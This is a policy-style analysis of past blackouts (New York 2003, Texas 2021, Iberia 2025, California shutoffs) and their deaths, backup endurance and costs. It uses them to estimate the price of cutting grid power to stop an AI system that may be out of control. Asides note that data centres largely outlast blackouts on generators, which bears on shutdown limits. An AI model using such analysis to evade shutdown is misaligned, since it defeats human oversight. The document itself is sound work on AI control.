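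The blackout also made it harder for officials to see the harm. Beatty and colleagues note that the city's health department lost the electronic data it used to spot unusual patterns of illness. Officials who ordered a power cut and planned to reverse it if too many people fell ill would need to count patients without relying on the grid.

### Medical equipment at home

*Effects of the August 2003 blackout* (Prezant, Clair and colleagues, 2005) found that respiratory calls to New York City's ambulance service rose by 189%, far more than cardiac calls. One reason was that equipment in people's homes had stopped working. Montefiore Medical Center, one of the city's largest hospitals, treated 65 emergency patients whose ventilators, oxygen compressors or other breathing devices had failed, and admitted 37 of them. It saw no such patients in the weeks before and after the blackout. At another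 New York hospital, 23 of the 255 patients who arrived in 24 hours reported a failed medical device, according to Undark's *Power Outages Are Increasing. Can Medical Equipment Users Adapt?* (2021).

Most of the people at risk use an oxygen concentrator, a machine that extracts oxygen from room air. Its battery typically lasts two to four hours, or up to 12 with external packs and the lowest setting, according to *Who's at Risk When the Power Goes Out?* by Molinari, Chen and colleagues. Sicker patients need higher settings, which drain the battery sooner, and they deteriorate faster once it is empty. In New York the power failed at about 4:10 p.m. and did not return to any neighbourhood until early the next morning, so a patient who relied on one battery would have run out of oxygen that evening. The patient would then have needed an oxygen cylinder, if there was one in the flat, or had to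 call an overloaded dispatch centre.

Dialysis patients can survive for days without power because they usually need a machine to filter their blood only three times a week. Clinics also tend to have emergency plans. A long outage is still dangerous for patients. After Hurricane Sandy cut power to more than two million New Yorkers, dialysis patients missed treatments and emergency visits for kidney conditions rose, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

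Molinari and colleagues estimated that about 685,000 Americans were living at home with ventilators or oxygen concentrators in 2012. They found a rate of 218 per 100,000 in insurance claims from people with private cover through an employer, and applied it to the whole population. More than three-quarters of these patients were over 65. The estimate could be wrong if people with other insurance, or none, use this equipment at a different rate. The number of patients has probably grown since 2012 as the population has aged. At the 2012 rate, a blackout on the scale of 2003 would affect about 109,000 such patients.

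A broader definition gives much larger numbers. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6% of the city's households include somebody who uses electric medical equipment, such as a nebuliser for asthma. The share is nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods, which tend to be poorer. For many of these people a few hours without power is only an inconvenience, so the narrower count is a better guide to how many would be in immediate danger.

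Before a deliberate cut, officials could in principle warn these patients or bring them batteries, but would first have to identify them. Insurance claims identified such patients in New Orleans with 93% accuracy, while the city's own register of people with special medical needs listed fewer than 2.5% of them. *When the Power Fails*, from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), warns that registers can also do harm, because people who sign up may expect rescue and make no plan of their own.

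### Applying New York's figures elsewhere

New York in 2003 may be an unusually bad case because so many of its residents depend on lifts, pumped water and the subway. *The power of power* (Simply Statistics, 2012) applied the city's 28% increase in deaths to a three-day outage in Baltimore, where about 17 people die on a normal summer day, and estimated 14 additional deaths. It called applying New York's figure to Baltimore "a BIG if".

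Some later studies found similar effects. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with residents of homes that did not. Deaths within seven days were roughly 25% higher in the homes that lost power. Both groups went through the same hurricane, which helps separate the effect of the outage from that of the storm, although homes that lost power may also have suffered more damage.

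Studies of other outages found much smaller effects on deaths. Local outages in New York between 2002 and 2014 were associated with 2% to 6% more deaths. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on deaths in the Tokyo area, and suggested that the 2003 blackout differed partly because it happened while people were out. For the ten-hour blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, a 4.2% increase. The interval around that estimate runs from −35 to 330, so the true number could be zero. The increase among people aged 65 to 84, estimated at 94 deaths, was clearer.

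These rates allow a rough estimate of the deaths from a deliberate cut. The 2003 blackout cut off about 800,000 people for each gigawatt of demand lost, so a region that draws 30 gigawatts would have about 24 million residents. About 70 of them would die at the Spanish rate and about 270 at New York's. Valued at $13.7 million each, these deaths would add between $1 billion and $3.7 billion to the $9.8 billion cost of a day-long regional cut. Neither rate comes from an outage much longer than a day. In a longer one, hospitals would need fuel deliveries and dialysis patients would begin to miss treatments, so doubling the length of the outage could more than double the deaths.

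## Texas 2021: ordered power cuts that reduced the fuel supply

In February 2021 millions of Texans lost power in freezing weather, some for as long as four days. Most of the outage was deliberate. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, ordered local utilities to disconnect customers after the cold had disabled so many power stations that the whole grid was close to collapse. The ordered cuts lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts (MW). Together with smaller cuts in neighbouring states, they were the largest controlled load shedding in American history, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid (NERC).

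### Two hours on 15 February

American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, protective relays disconnect the generators, which makes the shortage worse.

At 8 p.m. on 14 February, demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. From about 10 p.m. power stations began to fail in quick succession, and the grid lost roughly 6,000 MW of generation in three hours, more than half of it because equipment had frozen. ERCOT could import only 1,220 MW, because the Texas grid has few links to its neighbours.

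ERCOT's rules define three levels of emergency, based mainly on how much of its reserve can respond within seconds. When that amount falls below 2,300 MW, ERCOT can call on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand, and it did so at 12:15 a.m. It declared the second level at 1:07. When the amount falls below 1,430 MW, ERCOT can cut off ordinary customers. That happened at 1:18, and ERCOT ordered the first cut at 1:20.

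| Time | Frequency | Additional cut ordered | Total ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 a.m. | Above 59.6 Hz, rising | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW |

The first cut brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, but between 1:35 and 1:49 the grid lost another 3,200 MW of generation. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on relays at power stations producing about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the state's supply at the time. If the timer had run out, those stations would have disconnected, which might have shut down the whole grid. The frequency fell as low as 59.304 Hz but rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

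By 2:30 the grid was stable enough for ERCOT to reconnect 1,500 MW. But power stations kept failing through the day, and by 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 MW.

### Why the operators acted within minutes

ERCOT's staff had a measurement that nobody disputed, a written rule for what to do at each level, and the authority to give orders to the utilities, so they did not have to argue about whether there was an emergency. They also knew that waiting would probably do far more harm than cutting power, and that they would see the consequences within minutes. FERC and NERC caution that only a detailed simulation could show how far a collapse would have spread, but the operators had no reason to risk one in the hope that it would be mild.

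The grid operators also did not need to know what had caused the shortage. A shortage of 1,000 MW lowers the frequency in the same way whether the cause is a frozen valve or an empty gas pipe, and cutting demand corrects it either way. Officials facing an AI system that might be out of control would have no such measurement, and the right cut would depend on where the system was running.

Even so, ERCOT started small. Of the first 10,500 MW of cuts, it ordered 8,500 in the ten minutes from 1:50, when the danger was already extreme. This was reasonable because operators could tell from the grid's frequency almost at once whether a cut had been big enough. With an AI system, officials might not learn for days that their first cut had missed a copy.

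### How rotating cuts became outages of days

Before the storm, Texans heard that they should prepare for short rolling outages, in which neighbourhoods take turns losing power. But a University of Houston survey reported by the Texas Tribune (2021) found that almost 70% of people on the main grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours.

Utilities can rotate power cuts only if there are enough other customers to take a turn. They do not cut circuits that serve hospitals, police stations and other critical users. They must also keep circuits carrying at least 25% of demand switched on, so that relays can disconnect them automatically as a last resort if the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz. If critical circuits carried 30% of demand, a figure chosen only for illustration, 45% would be left to share the cuts. Cutting 28% of demand, as ERCOT required at the worst point, would then leave more than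 60% of those customers without power at any moment. In practice, the utilities ran so short of circuits that they had to use some of those reserved for the automatic relays.

*Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, by Golding, Kumar and Mertens, puts the average cut at close to 14,000 MW over 70.5 hours. This is about a fifth of the record demand, so if all customers had shared the cuts equally, each would have lost power for about 14 hours in total. Exempting critical users therefore made the outage much longer for everyone else, including people with oxygen machines at home, whose homes are usually on ordinary circuits. Some critical users lost power too. After the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps.

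Officials who blacked out a region to stop an AI system could not rotate the outages among neighborhoods, because restoring power to a neighborhood would also restore it to the machines there.

### The loop between gas and electricity

Many Texan power stations burn gas that arrives by pipeline, and the gas industry needs electricity to run wells, processing plants and some compressors. When utilities cut power to a gas site, less fuel reached the power stations, so they generated less. ERCOT then had to order deeper cuts, which could hit more gas sites.

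Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. ERCOT told the utilities how much power to cut, and they chose which circuits to turn off. ERCOT did not foresee that its orders would reduce the fuel supply. It had some warning, because after a smaller freeze in 2011 federal investigators had named load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production.

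Sources disagree about how much the ordered power cuts reduced the gas supply. Two months after the storm, Golding and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, thought that cutting power to gas sites had done more damage than freezing, and called the result a "death spiral". FERC and NERC's later figures are more convincing because they draw on data from the producers. The two agencies attribute 58% of the fall in gas production to the weather, mainly freezing and icy roads, and only 21% to 24% to loss of power. Fallen power lines caused some of that loss, so the deliberate cuts account for a smaller, unknown share. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems, 60% already had them before ERCOT ordered any cuts.

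The cold started the gas shortage, and the power cuts made it somewhat worse. Gas supply problems caused about 27% of all generator failures across Texas and its neighbours. If failures rose in proportion to lost gas, loss of power at gas sites would explain only about 6% of all generator failures.

Nobody who ordered the power cuts knew they would reduce the fuel supply so little, and the reduction would have been easy to avoid. During the emergency, two utilities in the neighbouring grid contacted gas companies and either exempted them from the cuts or confirmed that the companies had their own generators. Most pipelines had little trouble because their compressors burn gas or have backup power.

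Officials who ordered a data centre cut off would probably know even less than ERCOT did about what the cut would disable, because the building's operator knows who its tenants are, but only the tenants know who depends on them. In the worst case, as in Texas, the cut would disable something people need to manage it, such as the systems that utilities use to restore power.

### Deaths from the cuts and deaths from the cold

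The state health department, Texas DSHS (2021), confirmed 246 deaths related to the storm. It counted a death only if a medical certifier verified the connection. Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes. The last column below is inferred from the cause of death.

| Cause | Deaths | Was the loss of power to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothermia and frostbite | 161 | Often, because homes lost their heating |
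| Existing illness made worse | 25 | Mostly, for example when oxygen or dialysis stopped |
| Road accidents | 22 | Rarely |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 | Mostly, from generators or cars that people ran for heat and power |
| Fires | 10 | Partly, when people burned wood to keep warm |
| Falls | 9 | Rarely |

Of those who died of hypothermia, 125 were 60 or older. Road accidents and falls caused only 31 of the 246 deaths, and most of those would have happened with the power on.

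Estimates of excess deaths are much higher. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 for the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. Ariel Karlinsky, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who advises the World Health Organization on counting COVID-19 deaths, estimated 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). COVID-19 is unlikely to explain the increase. Karlinsky told KUT (2022) that excess deaths in Texas had matched COVID-19 deaths in the weeks before the storm, then jumped while COVID-19 deaths were falling.

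The health department responded that these figures are a statistical exercise, Austin Monitor reports. They are, but the state probably missed many deaths from disease, as New York's official count did in 2003, so the true toll is probably closer to 700 than to 246.

Karlinsky blames the outage more than the cold because neighbouring states had the same storm, kept most of their power and saw no similar rise in deaths. The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive. Those states have far fewer people, so a rise would be harder to detect, and their homes may be better built for cold.

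The loss of water makes the effect of the power cuts harder to isolate. Burst pipes and stopped pumps left more than 14 million people under orders to boil their water, and about 49% of Texans had some disruption to their supply, according to *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021).

Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, came closer to separating these causes. They compared 231 Texan nursing homes that lost power or water with 943 that lost neither, and measured how the weekly death rate changed in each group after the storm:

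effect = (change in homes with an outage) − (change in other homes) = −0.15 − (−0.28) = 0.13 percentage points

Death rates fell in both groups, largely because of COVID-19 vaccines, but they fell less in the homes with an outage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.23 percentage points. The difference is roughly a quarter of the normal weekly death rate of about 0.5%, or some 40 deaths over the four weeks studied. The effect was largest, at 0.60 points, in homes that lost both power and water, while the effect of losing power alone was not statistically significant. The study leaves out the week of the storm and the week after it, so it misses anyone whom the outage killed quickly. It could also overstate the effect if vaccination was slower in the homes that lost power.

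ERCOT's orders can't fairly be blamed for all the deaths during the outages, because power stations had already failed and the whole state might have lost power without the orders. But an off-switch should be compared with a working grid, since officials would be cutting power that people could otherwise have had. The Texan cuts totalled about 987,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), slightly more than ICF Consulting's estimate for the 2003 blackout. If 702 people died for that amount, the day-long regional cut of 720,000 MWh discussed earlier would kill about 510, almost twice as many as at New York's rate. This estimate applies to severe cold and is too high for mild weather.

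### What the storm cost

Golding and colleagues at the Dallas Fed repeated other people's early estimates that the Texan economy lost $80 billion to $130 billion, and called them very uncertain. The figure is now widely credited to the Dallas Fed itself. It includes direct and indirect losses from both the freeze and the outages, although FERC and NERC describe it as the cost of the outages. Claims Journal's *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says* (2021) gives another early estimate, from the disaster modeller Chuck Watson, who thought preventive measures could have avoided about 90% of the losses. Insured losses, which are easier to measure, were between $10 billion and $20 billion.

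Golding and colleagues' own estimate is only $4.3 billion, based on a value of lost load of $6,733 per MWh for firms and $117.60 for households. The household value is far too low. It is roughly what a family pays for the electricity, and Brattle's survey found a value more than 30 times higher for a one-hour outage. Using Brattle's 16-hour average for all Texan customers would raise the estimate to $13.4 billion.

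Most of the remaining gap is damage that a value of lost load does not capture, such as burst pipes and stopped factories. Texas has nearly three-quarters of America's capacity to make basic chemicals, and as much as 80% of it was offline after the storm. Some of these losses came from the cold itself, and others from the lack of heating in buildings. A deliberate cut in mild weather would not freeze pipes, so $4 billion to $13 billion is a better guide to its cost than the larger figure.

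### What Texas changed

After the 2011 freeze, Texas passed no law requiring power plants to prepare for winter. It passed Senate Bill 3 after the 2021 freeze, and the law took effect that June. The law requires regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical customers. It also requires a state committee to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. Gas facilities that appear on the map and directly supply power plants must prepare for severe weather and accept inspections.

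Only facilities that are prepared to operate in a weather emergency can be designated as critical. Sparing a well that will freeze anyway does little good, but the rule means that utilities may still cut power to an unprepared site that would have kept producing.

These measures are cheap compared with the losses. Golding and colleagues put the cost of protecting new oil and gas wells across the state at $85 million to $200 million a year. Even using their low estimate of the damage, and assuming one such freeze a decade, it would be worth spending up to $430 million a year.

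*Texas electrical grid remains vulnerable to extreme weather events* (Golding, 2023) reports that the new rules had fixed many of the weaknesses by January 2023, but that critical gaps remained. Power plants and gas facilities failed again in a cold spell around Christmas 2022. Texas avoided rolling blackouts, so the cold spell didn't test whether the utilities' new lists of critical gas sites were complete.

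## Iberia 2025: how long phones, water and emergency services last on backup power

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their grid power. More than 50 million people had no electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Demand just before the collapse was 30.7 gigawatts (GW), according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry. This is close to the demand of the 30 GW region in the earlier cost estimate for a day-long cut. The day was also mild and there was no storm damage, so the blackout is a good test of backup endurance, or how long a service keeps running on batteries, generators and stored fuel after the grid fails.

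### Why the grid collapsed in seconds

In Spain the voltage was too high and operators had almost no time to correct it, whereas operators in Texas had several minutes to correct a shortage of power. Generators disconnect themselves when the voltage rises too far. Many Spanish generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and set off the next.

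The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, puts the first large loss of generation, 355 megawatts (MW) near Granada, at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. The Iberian grid lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada loss, it had no power.

Relays in both countries automatically disconnected customers, as intended, but this measure is designed for a shortage of power. It can make an overvoltage worse, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power. The Spanish operators could lower the voltage with devices called shunt reactors, but they had to switch them on by hand. About 58% of that capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

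### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can start. Restarting a dead grid without outside power is called a black start. Hydroelectric stations suit this because a battery or a small diesel engine provides enough power to open the water gates. The station then energises a dead line and supplies a small group of customers. Operators have to add customers and generation together, because adding too many customers at once will slow the generator until it shuts down. Each restarted station forms a small electrical island, and operators can join two islands when their voltage, frequency and timing match.

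Importing power from a neighbour whose grid is still running is usually quicker than a black start. Spain did both. Portugal had to begin with black starts because its grid connects only to Spain's.

The table gives the main steps in Spanish time. Most come from ENTSO-E (2025). Others come from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025), the trade publications PAC World and Power Peak Digest, and *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025) by the Portuguese grid operator REN.

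| Time | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| 12:35–12:44 | Power arrives from France | Operator asks two stations to attempt a black start |
| 13:04 | Power arrives from Morocco | |
| By 13:30 | Several hydroelectric stations begin black starts | |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running | |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | | The two stations start, after failed attempts |
| About 17:00 | Some customers in ten regions have power | |
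| 18:36 | | Power arrives from Spain |
| 23:00 | | 85 of 89 substations are live; about 2.5 million customers have power |
| 00:22 | | Whole transmission grid is live |
| 04:00 | Whole transmission grid is live | |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of demand is back | |

Spain had a live substation within about ten minutes, while Portugal needed more than three and a half hours to get its first station running. Black starts failed in several parts of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, which then had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. At 23:00 nearly all of Portugal's substations were live, but well under half of its roughly 6.5 million customers had electricity.

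Power Magazine reports that restoration was slower because local distributors and power stations lost their voice communications. Engineers needed telephones to restore power, and the telephones needed power to work, much as gas and electricity supplies depended on each other in Texas. Small solar installations without remote control also made the electrical islands unstable. ENTSO-E's panel recommends that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks, and that they test black starts every three years, but both recommendations are voluntary.

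Officials who blacked out one region to stop an AI system would normally leave the surrounding grid running, so they could restart the region with power from its neighbours, as Spain did. What happened in Portugal that afternoon is a better guide to a blackout in which the neighbours have also lost power.

### What stopped, hour by hour

Anything without a battery stopped immediately. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a talk to internet engineers, lists trains, trams, metros, lifts, traffic lights and electronic payments. *España intenta recuperarse tras un apagón histórico* (10minhotel, 2025) reports that the blackout stopped 116 medium- and long-distance trains, affecting 30,000 to 35,000 people. Shops that stayed open could take only cash, and most cash machines need the same electricity and network links as card terminals, so people could spend little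 more than the cash they were carrying. Power Technology (2025) reports that oil refineries closed, hospitals suspended routine operations, and Spain's interior ministry deployed 30,000 police officers to keep order.

Home internet failed as soon as the router lost power, even where the provider's equipment was still working. The Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* found that traffic at four internet exchanges, where networks pass data to each other, fell by 33% to 70% within minutes. The Internet Society also reports that traffic to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, fell to about 80% below the previous week's level in Spain and 90% below in Portugal.

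Mobile service lasted longer. According to measurements by the network-testing company Ookla, published by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, small cells and other sites with little backup power went off within 30 minutes. After two hours, about 12% of the worst-hit operator's customers had no service. Beck Peccoz reports that mobile data failed after about two hours and calls after about four. Both accounts can be right, because a phone may show a signal on a network too congested to use. People who had lost their home internet switched to mobile, and phones near dead sites connected to those still running. In an analysis quoted by BeBeez, Ookla thought this extra load probably did much to slow the networks.

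In Portugal, mobile service was at its worst six to eight hours after the power failed, according to The Portugal News (2025). Up to 90% of customers of Digi, an operator with a newer network, had no coverage for more than 24 hours, twice as long as the blackout. They probably still could not use their phones for much of the next day, after power had returned. Customers of Digi's rival MEO, which had installed batteries widely, did much better.

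Emergency calls depended on the same mobile sites. A phone can normally call 112, the European emergency number, through any operator's network, which helps when one company has a fault. This helped less during the blackout because the operators' networks deteriorated at almost the same time, as TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators* describes.

Water can last longer than phones where it flows downhill from a reservoir or tower, but it stops when the stored water runs out. Flats that rely on an electric pump in the building lose water immediately. The Portuguese grid operator, REN, put water supply among its priorities for reconnection, along with hospitals, security forces and transport, according to its *Power supply restored in northern Greater Porto and Santarém region* (2025).

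Fuel was a problem for everyone who relied on a generator. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, and the roads were jammed because the traffic lights were out. Beck Peccoz reports that tanker trucks could not be refilled, so a site could count only on the fuel already in its tank.

Large data centres, however, mostly kept running. The Internet Society found that the routers and data centres at the core of the network ran on generators and batteries throughout the blackout, although Beck Peccoz notes that some small data centres eventually failed. Ten hours without power disrupted the lives of more than 50 million people but would probably not have stopped an AI model in a well-equipped building. To be sure of stopping it, officials would have to keep the region's power off until the site's fuel ran out, or disable its generators too. A campus that only trains models may be easier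 to stop, because its owner can resume training from a saved copy and so has less reason to pay for backup.

The entries below for cash machines, water, hospitals and petrol stations are based on how such services usually work, and the others on what happened in Iberia.

| Service | Backup endurance | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Electric trains, lifts, traffic lights | Usually none | Few have their own supply |
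| Card payments, most cash machines | Usually none | Terminals and network links both need power |
| Home internet | None without a battery | The customer's router |
| Petrol stations | Usually none | Electric pumps |
| Small mobile cells | Under 30 minutes | Little or no battery |
| Larger mobile sites | Often 2 to 4 hours, some much longer | Battery size and the number of users |
| Emergency calls | As long as a nearby mobile site works | The caller's end usually fails first |
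| Tap water | None on some upper floors; hours or longer elsewhere | Stored water and pumps |
| Hospitals | Often a day or more for essential circuits | Fuel on site and working generators |
| Large data centres | Most lasted through the blackout | Fuel on site |

### Why phone batteries last hours and not days

A mobile site that draws 4 kilowatts (an illustrative figure) needs 16 kilowatt-hours of battery to run for four hours and 96 to run for a day. The larger battery holds about as much energy as a big electric car's, and a national operator would need one at each of thousands of sites. Most power cuts are short, so the first hour or two of battery capacity is used regularly, while the rest may go unused for years.

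Generators run longer than batteries but need space, maintenance and fuel deliveries. TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* notes that large backup systems are hard to install in dense city networks and expensive to extend to remote areas. Using less power is a cheaper way to make batteries last longer. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* says that Portuguese operators adjusted their networks to save energy and keep sites running.

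An operator also has limited reason to buy backup, because it loses little revenue when a customer cannot call an ambulance. Regulators can require more backup, but this has proved difficult. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule in 2007 requiring larger operators to have eight hours of backup at mobile sites and 24 hours at their main exchanges. The mobile industry challenged the rule in court, arguing that it would be impractical at many sites. A court suspended the rule, the White House budget office refused to approve its reporting requirements in 2008, and the commission abandoned the rule.

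Britain's standard is lower. Its regulator, Ofcom, expects landline companies to offer customers who depend on their landline at least one hour of emergency calls in a power cut. In 2023 it considered a similar standard for mobile masts and estimated that an hour of backup across the networks would cost roughly £1 billion to £2 billion.

One hour of backup power would have covered about a tenth of the Iberian blackout, and even with the backup required by the abandoned American rule, many Portuguese customers would have lost their signal before their power returned. The Government of Portugal (2026), responding to ENTSO-E's final report, lists how long telecommunications can run on backup power among the weaknesses the blackout exposed. Until backup improves, officials planning a deliberate cut should assume they have two to four hours to reach people by phone, and less for anyone who needs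 mobile data.

### What the day cost

CEOE, the Spanish employers' confederation, estimated the loss from the blackout at €1.6 billion, about 0.1% of Spain's annual output. The investment bank RBC put it at €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. Both estimates came out within days, before anyone could know how much of the lost work people would make up later.

To compare these losses with other blackouts, they have to be divided by the energy not served. REN's *Relatório da Qualidade de Serviço* (2026) puts Portugal's at 55,489 megawatt-hours (MWh), equivalent to about ten hours of the country's normal supply. Spain's has to be estimated. Its load was 25.2 GW just before the collapse, according to the think tank Agora Energiewende. If Spain also lost the equivalent of ten hours, it went without about 252,000 MWh:

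€1.6 billion ÷ 252,000 MWh ≈ €6,300 per MWh

The result would be €8,000 per MWh if Spain lost 200,000 MWh and €5,300 if it lost 300,000. RBC's range gives about €8,900 to €17,900 per MWh if the whole loss was in Spain.

At the exchange rate then, €6,300 was about $7,200. That is a little below Anderson Economic Group's range for the 2003 blackout in 2024 prices, and roughly half of Brattle's Texas survey value for a 16-hour outage. But the Texas value falls within RBC's range, so the survey method may be less wrong than it appears from the employers' figure.

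The employers' figure is also very close to Spain's output per megawatt-hour, about €6,400 (some €1.6 trillion divided by 250 million MWh), a crude measure that ignores any work made up later. A permanent loss of €1.6 billion would have cut the quarter's output by about 0.4%, but the Spanish economy grew by at least 0.7% that quarter, slightly faster than in the quarter before, so businesses probably recovered much of what they lost.

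Several things kept the cost down. Nobody needed much heating or air conditioning, no pipes froze, and people had hours of daylight in which to get home. Power returned to most places before food spoiled or hospitals needed much more fuel. France and Morocco could help restart the grid. A blackout in January, or one that lasted three days, would have cost more in total and possibly more per megawatt-hour, because it would have added damage and repairs to the lost output.

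Customers may not have recovered their losses, even though the total was low. Energy Market Price's *Portugal's energy regulator* (2026) reports that Portuguese customers get no automatic compensation, because the regulator judged the blackout an exceptional event that began outside the country. People affected by an emergency shutdown of an AI system could also get no automatic compensation, unless the law that authorises the shutdown provides it.

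### Deaths

Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Euro Weekly News' *Spain’s 2025 blackout one year on* (2026) describes several. Three members of one family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning after running a generator indoors to power medical equipment. A woman in Madrid died in a fire started by a candle, and a 46-year-old woman near Valencia died after losing her oxygen supply. In Portugal, a 77-year-old woman died when her ventilator's battery ran out and emergency help was slow to arrive. Most of these deaths involved medical equipment at home, even though the power was off for less than a day.

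The first Spanish estimate of excess deaths was 147, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, published in July 2026, used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout, allowing for temperature, holidays and COVID-19. It estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a 95% interval of 28 to 300, which excludes zero. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of those deaths. Portugal had no clear increase, with an estimate of six deaths and an interval of −65 to 73.

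The study gives the Spanish increase as 2.4%, which looks too low. García-García and colleagues' estimate implies that about 3,500 people would normally have died in those three days, and 167 extra deaths would be nearly 5% of that.

Over the whole week, the estimate for Spain falls to 72 excess deaths, with an interval of −202 to 319. This may be because some of the people who died had only days to live anyway, but the interval is too wide to tell. Ordinary variation over seven days could hide a real increase of 167 deaths.

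If the figure of 167 deaths is right, the blackout killed many people despite its low economic cost. It caused about one death for every 1,500 MWh not served, almost the same rate as the Texas power cuts, although Texas was freezing. The rates are similar partly because Spaniards use less electricity than Texans, so each MWh lost affects more people. Spain had about 4 deaths per million residents, against 24 in Texas. At the American value of $13.7 million per life, the Spanish deaths would add $2.3 billion to the cost, more than the employers' estimate of the whole economic loss.

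## California: cutting power in advance to prevent wildfires

A power line that breaks or touches a tree in dry, windy weather can start a wildfire, so California's electricity companies sometimes switch lines off before anything has gone wrong. These precautionary shutdowns, called public safety power shutoffs, are the closest precedent for cutting power on a warning alone. In November 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest electricity company, warned customers of a shutoff but did not carry it out. In October 2019, it cut off hundreds of thousands of customers at a time.

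### How a shutoff works

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state regulator, ruled in 2012 that utilities may cut power to protect public safety, according to its *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)*. It expects them to do so only as a last resort, but the companies make the final decision on when and where, according to Good Morning America.

PG&E's meteorologists forecast wind and dryness a few days ahead and compare the forecast with fixed thresholds. In 2018 the criteria included sustained winds above about 25 miles per hour and gusts above about 45, Utility Dive reports. If the forecast is bad enough, the company identifies the lines at risk and warns the customers they supply. The regulator requires a general warning first and a specific one at least an hour before the cut, according to NBC Bay Area.

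After the wind drops, crews inspect the lines before restoring power, because a branch lying on a dead line could start a fire when the line goes live again. After a shutoff in August 2021, PG&E sent out more than 1,300 ground patrols and 33 helicopters. They found at least ten cases of damage or debris, and PG&E thought at least four of these could have started a fire if the lines had been live (PG&E, 2021). Inspections lengthen the outage, but they also give some evidence of whether the cut was necessary.

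### November 2018: a warning without a cut

PG&E resisted shutoffs for years but changed its mind after the wine country fires of 2017, which killed 44 people. It carried out its first shutoff on 14 October 2018, cutting off about 60,000 customers. According to Insurance Journal's *PG&E Decided Not to Cut Power as Winds Raged Before California Wildfire* (2018), customers complained angrily and some filed claims for spoiled food and lost business, although crews found 18 places where the wind had damaged equipment.

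Three weeks later, on 6 November, PG&E opened its emergency centre and warned about 70,000 customers that it might cut their power on the 8th. At 6:15 a.m. on the 8th, its control centre recorded a fault on a high-voltage line in the Feather River Canyon, and minutes later people saw a fire under one of the line's towers. The Camp Fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than 90 minutes. It killed 85 people and destroyed about 18,800 buildings. By 1 p.m., more than six hours after the fire began, PG&E had made its final decision not to cut the power. In a statement published by YubaNet (2018), it said that "weather conditions did not warrant this safety measure".

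PG&E told the regulator that conditions never reached its shutoff threshold, but readings from the weather station nearest the tower make that debatable. The station recorded sustained winds of 24 to 32 mph and gusts of 41 to 52 mph between 9:13 p.m. and 5:13 a.m., according to the county prosecutor's report on the fire, which The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group, attached to a filing. A meteorologist who worked on the investigation found that such winds blow there about 20 times a year. Michael Wara, who directs a climate and energy policy programme at Stanford University, argued that a shutoff threshold has to be lower than the level at which danger begins. He is right in principle, but a threshold that low could have meant many cuts every year in this canyon.

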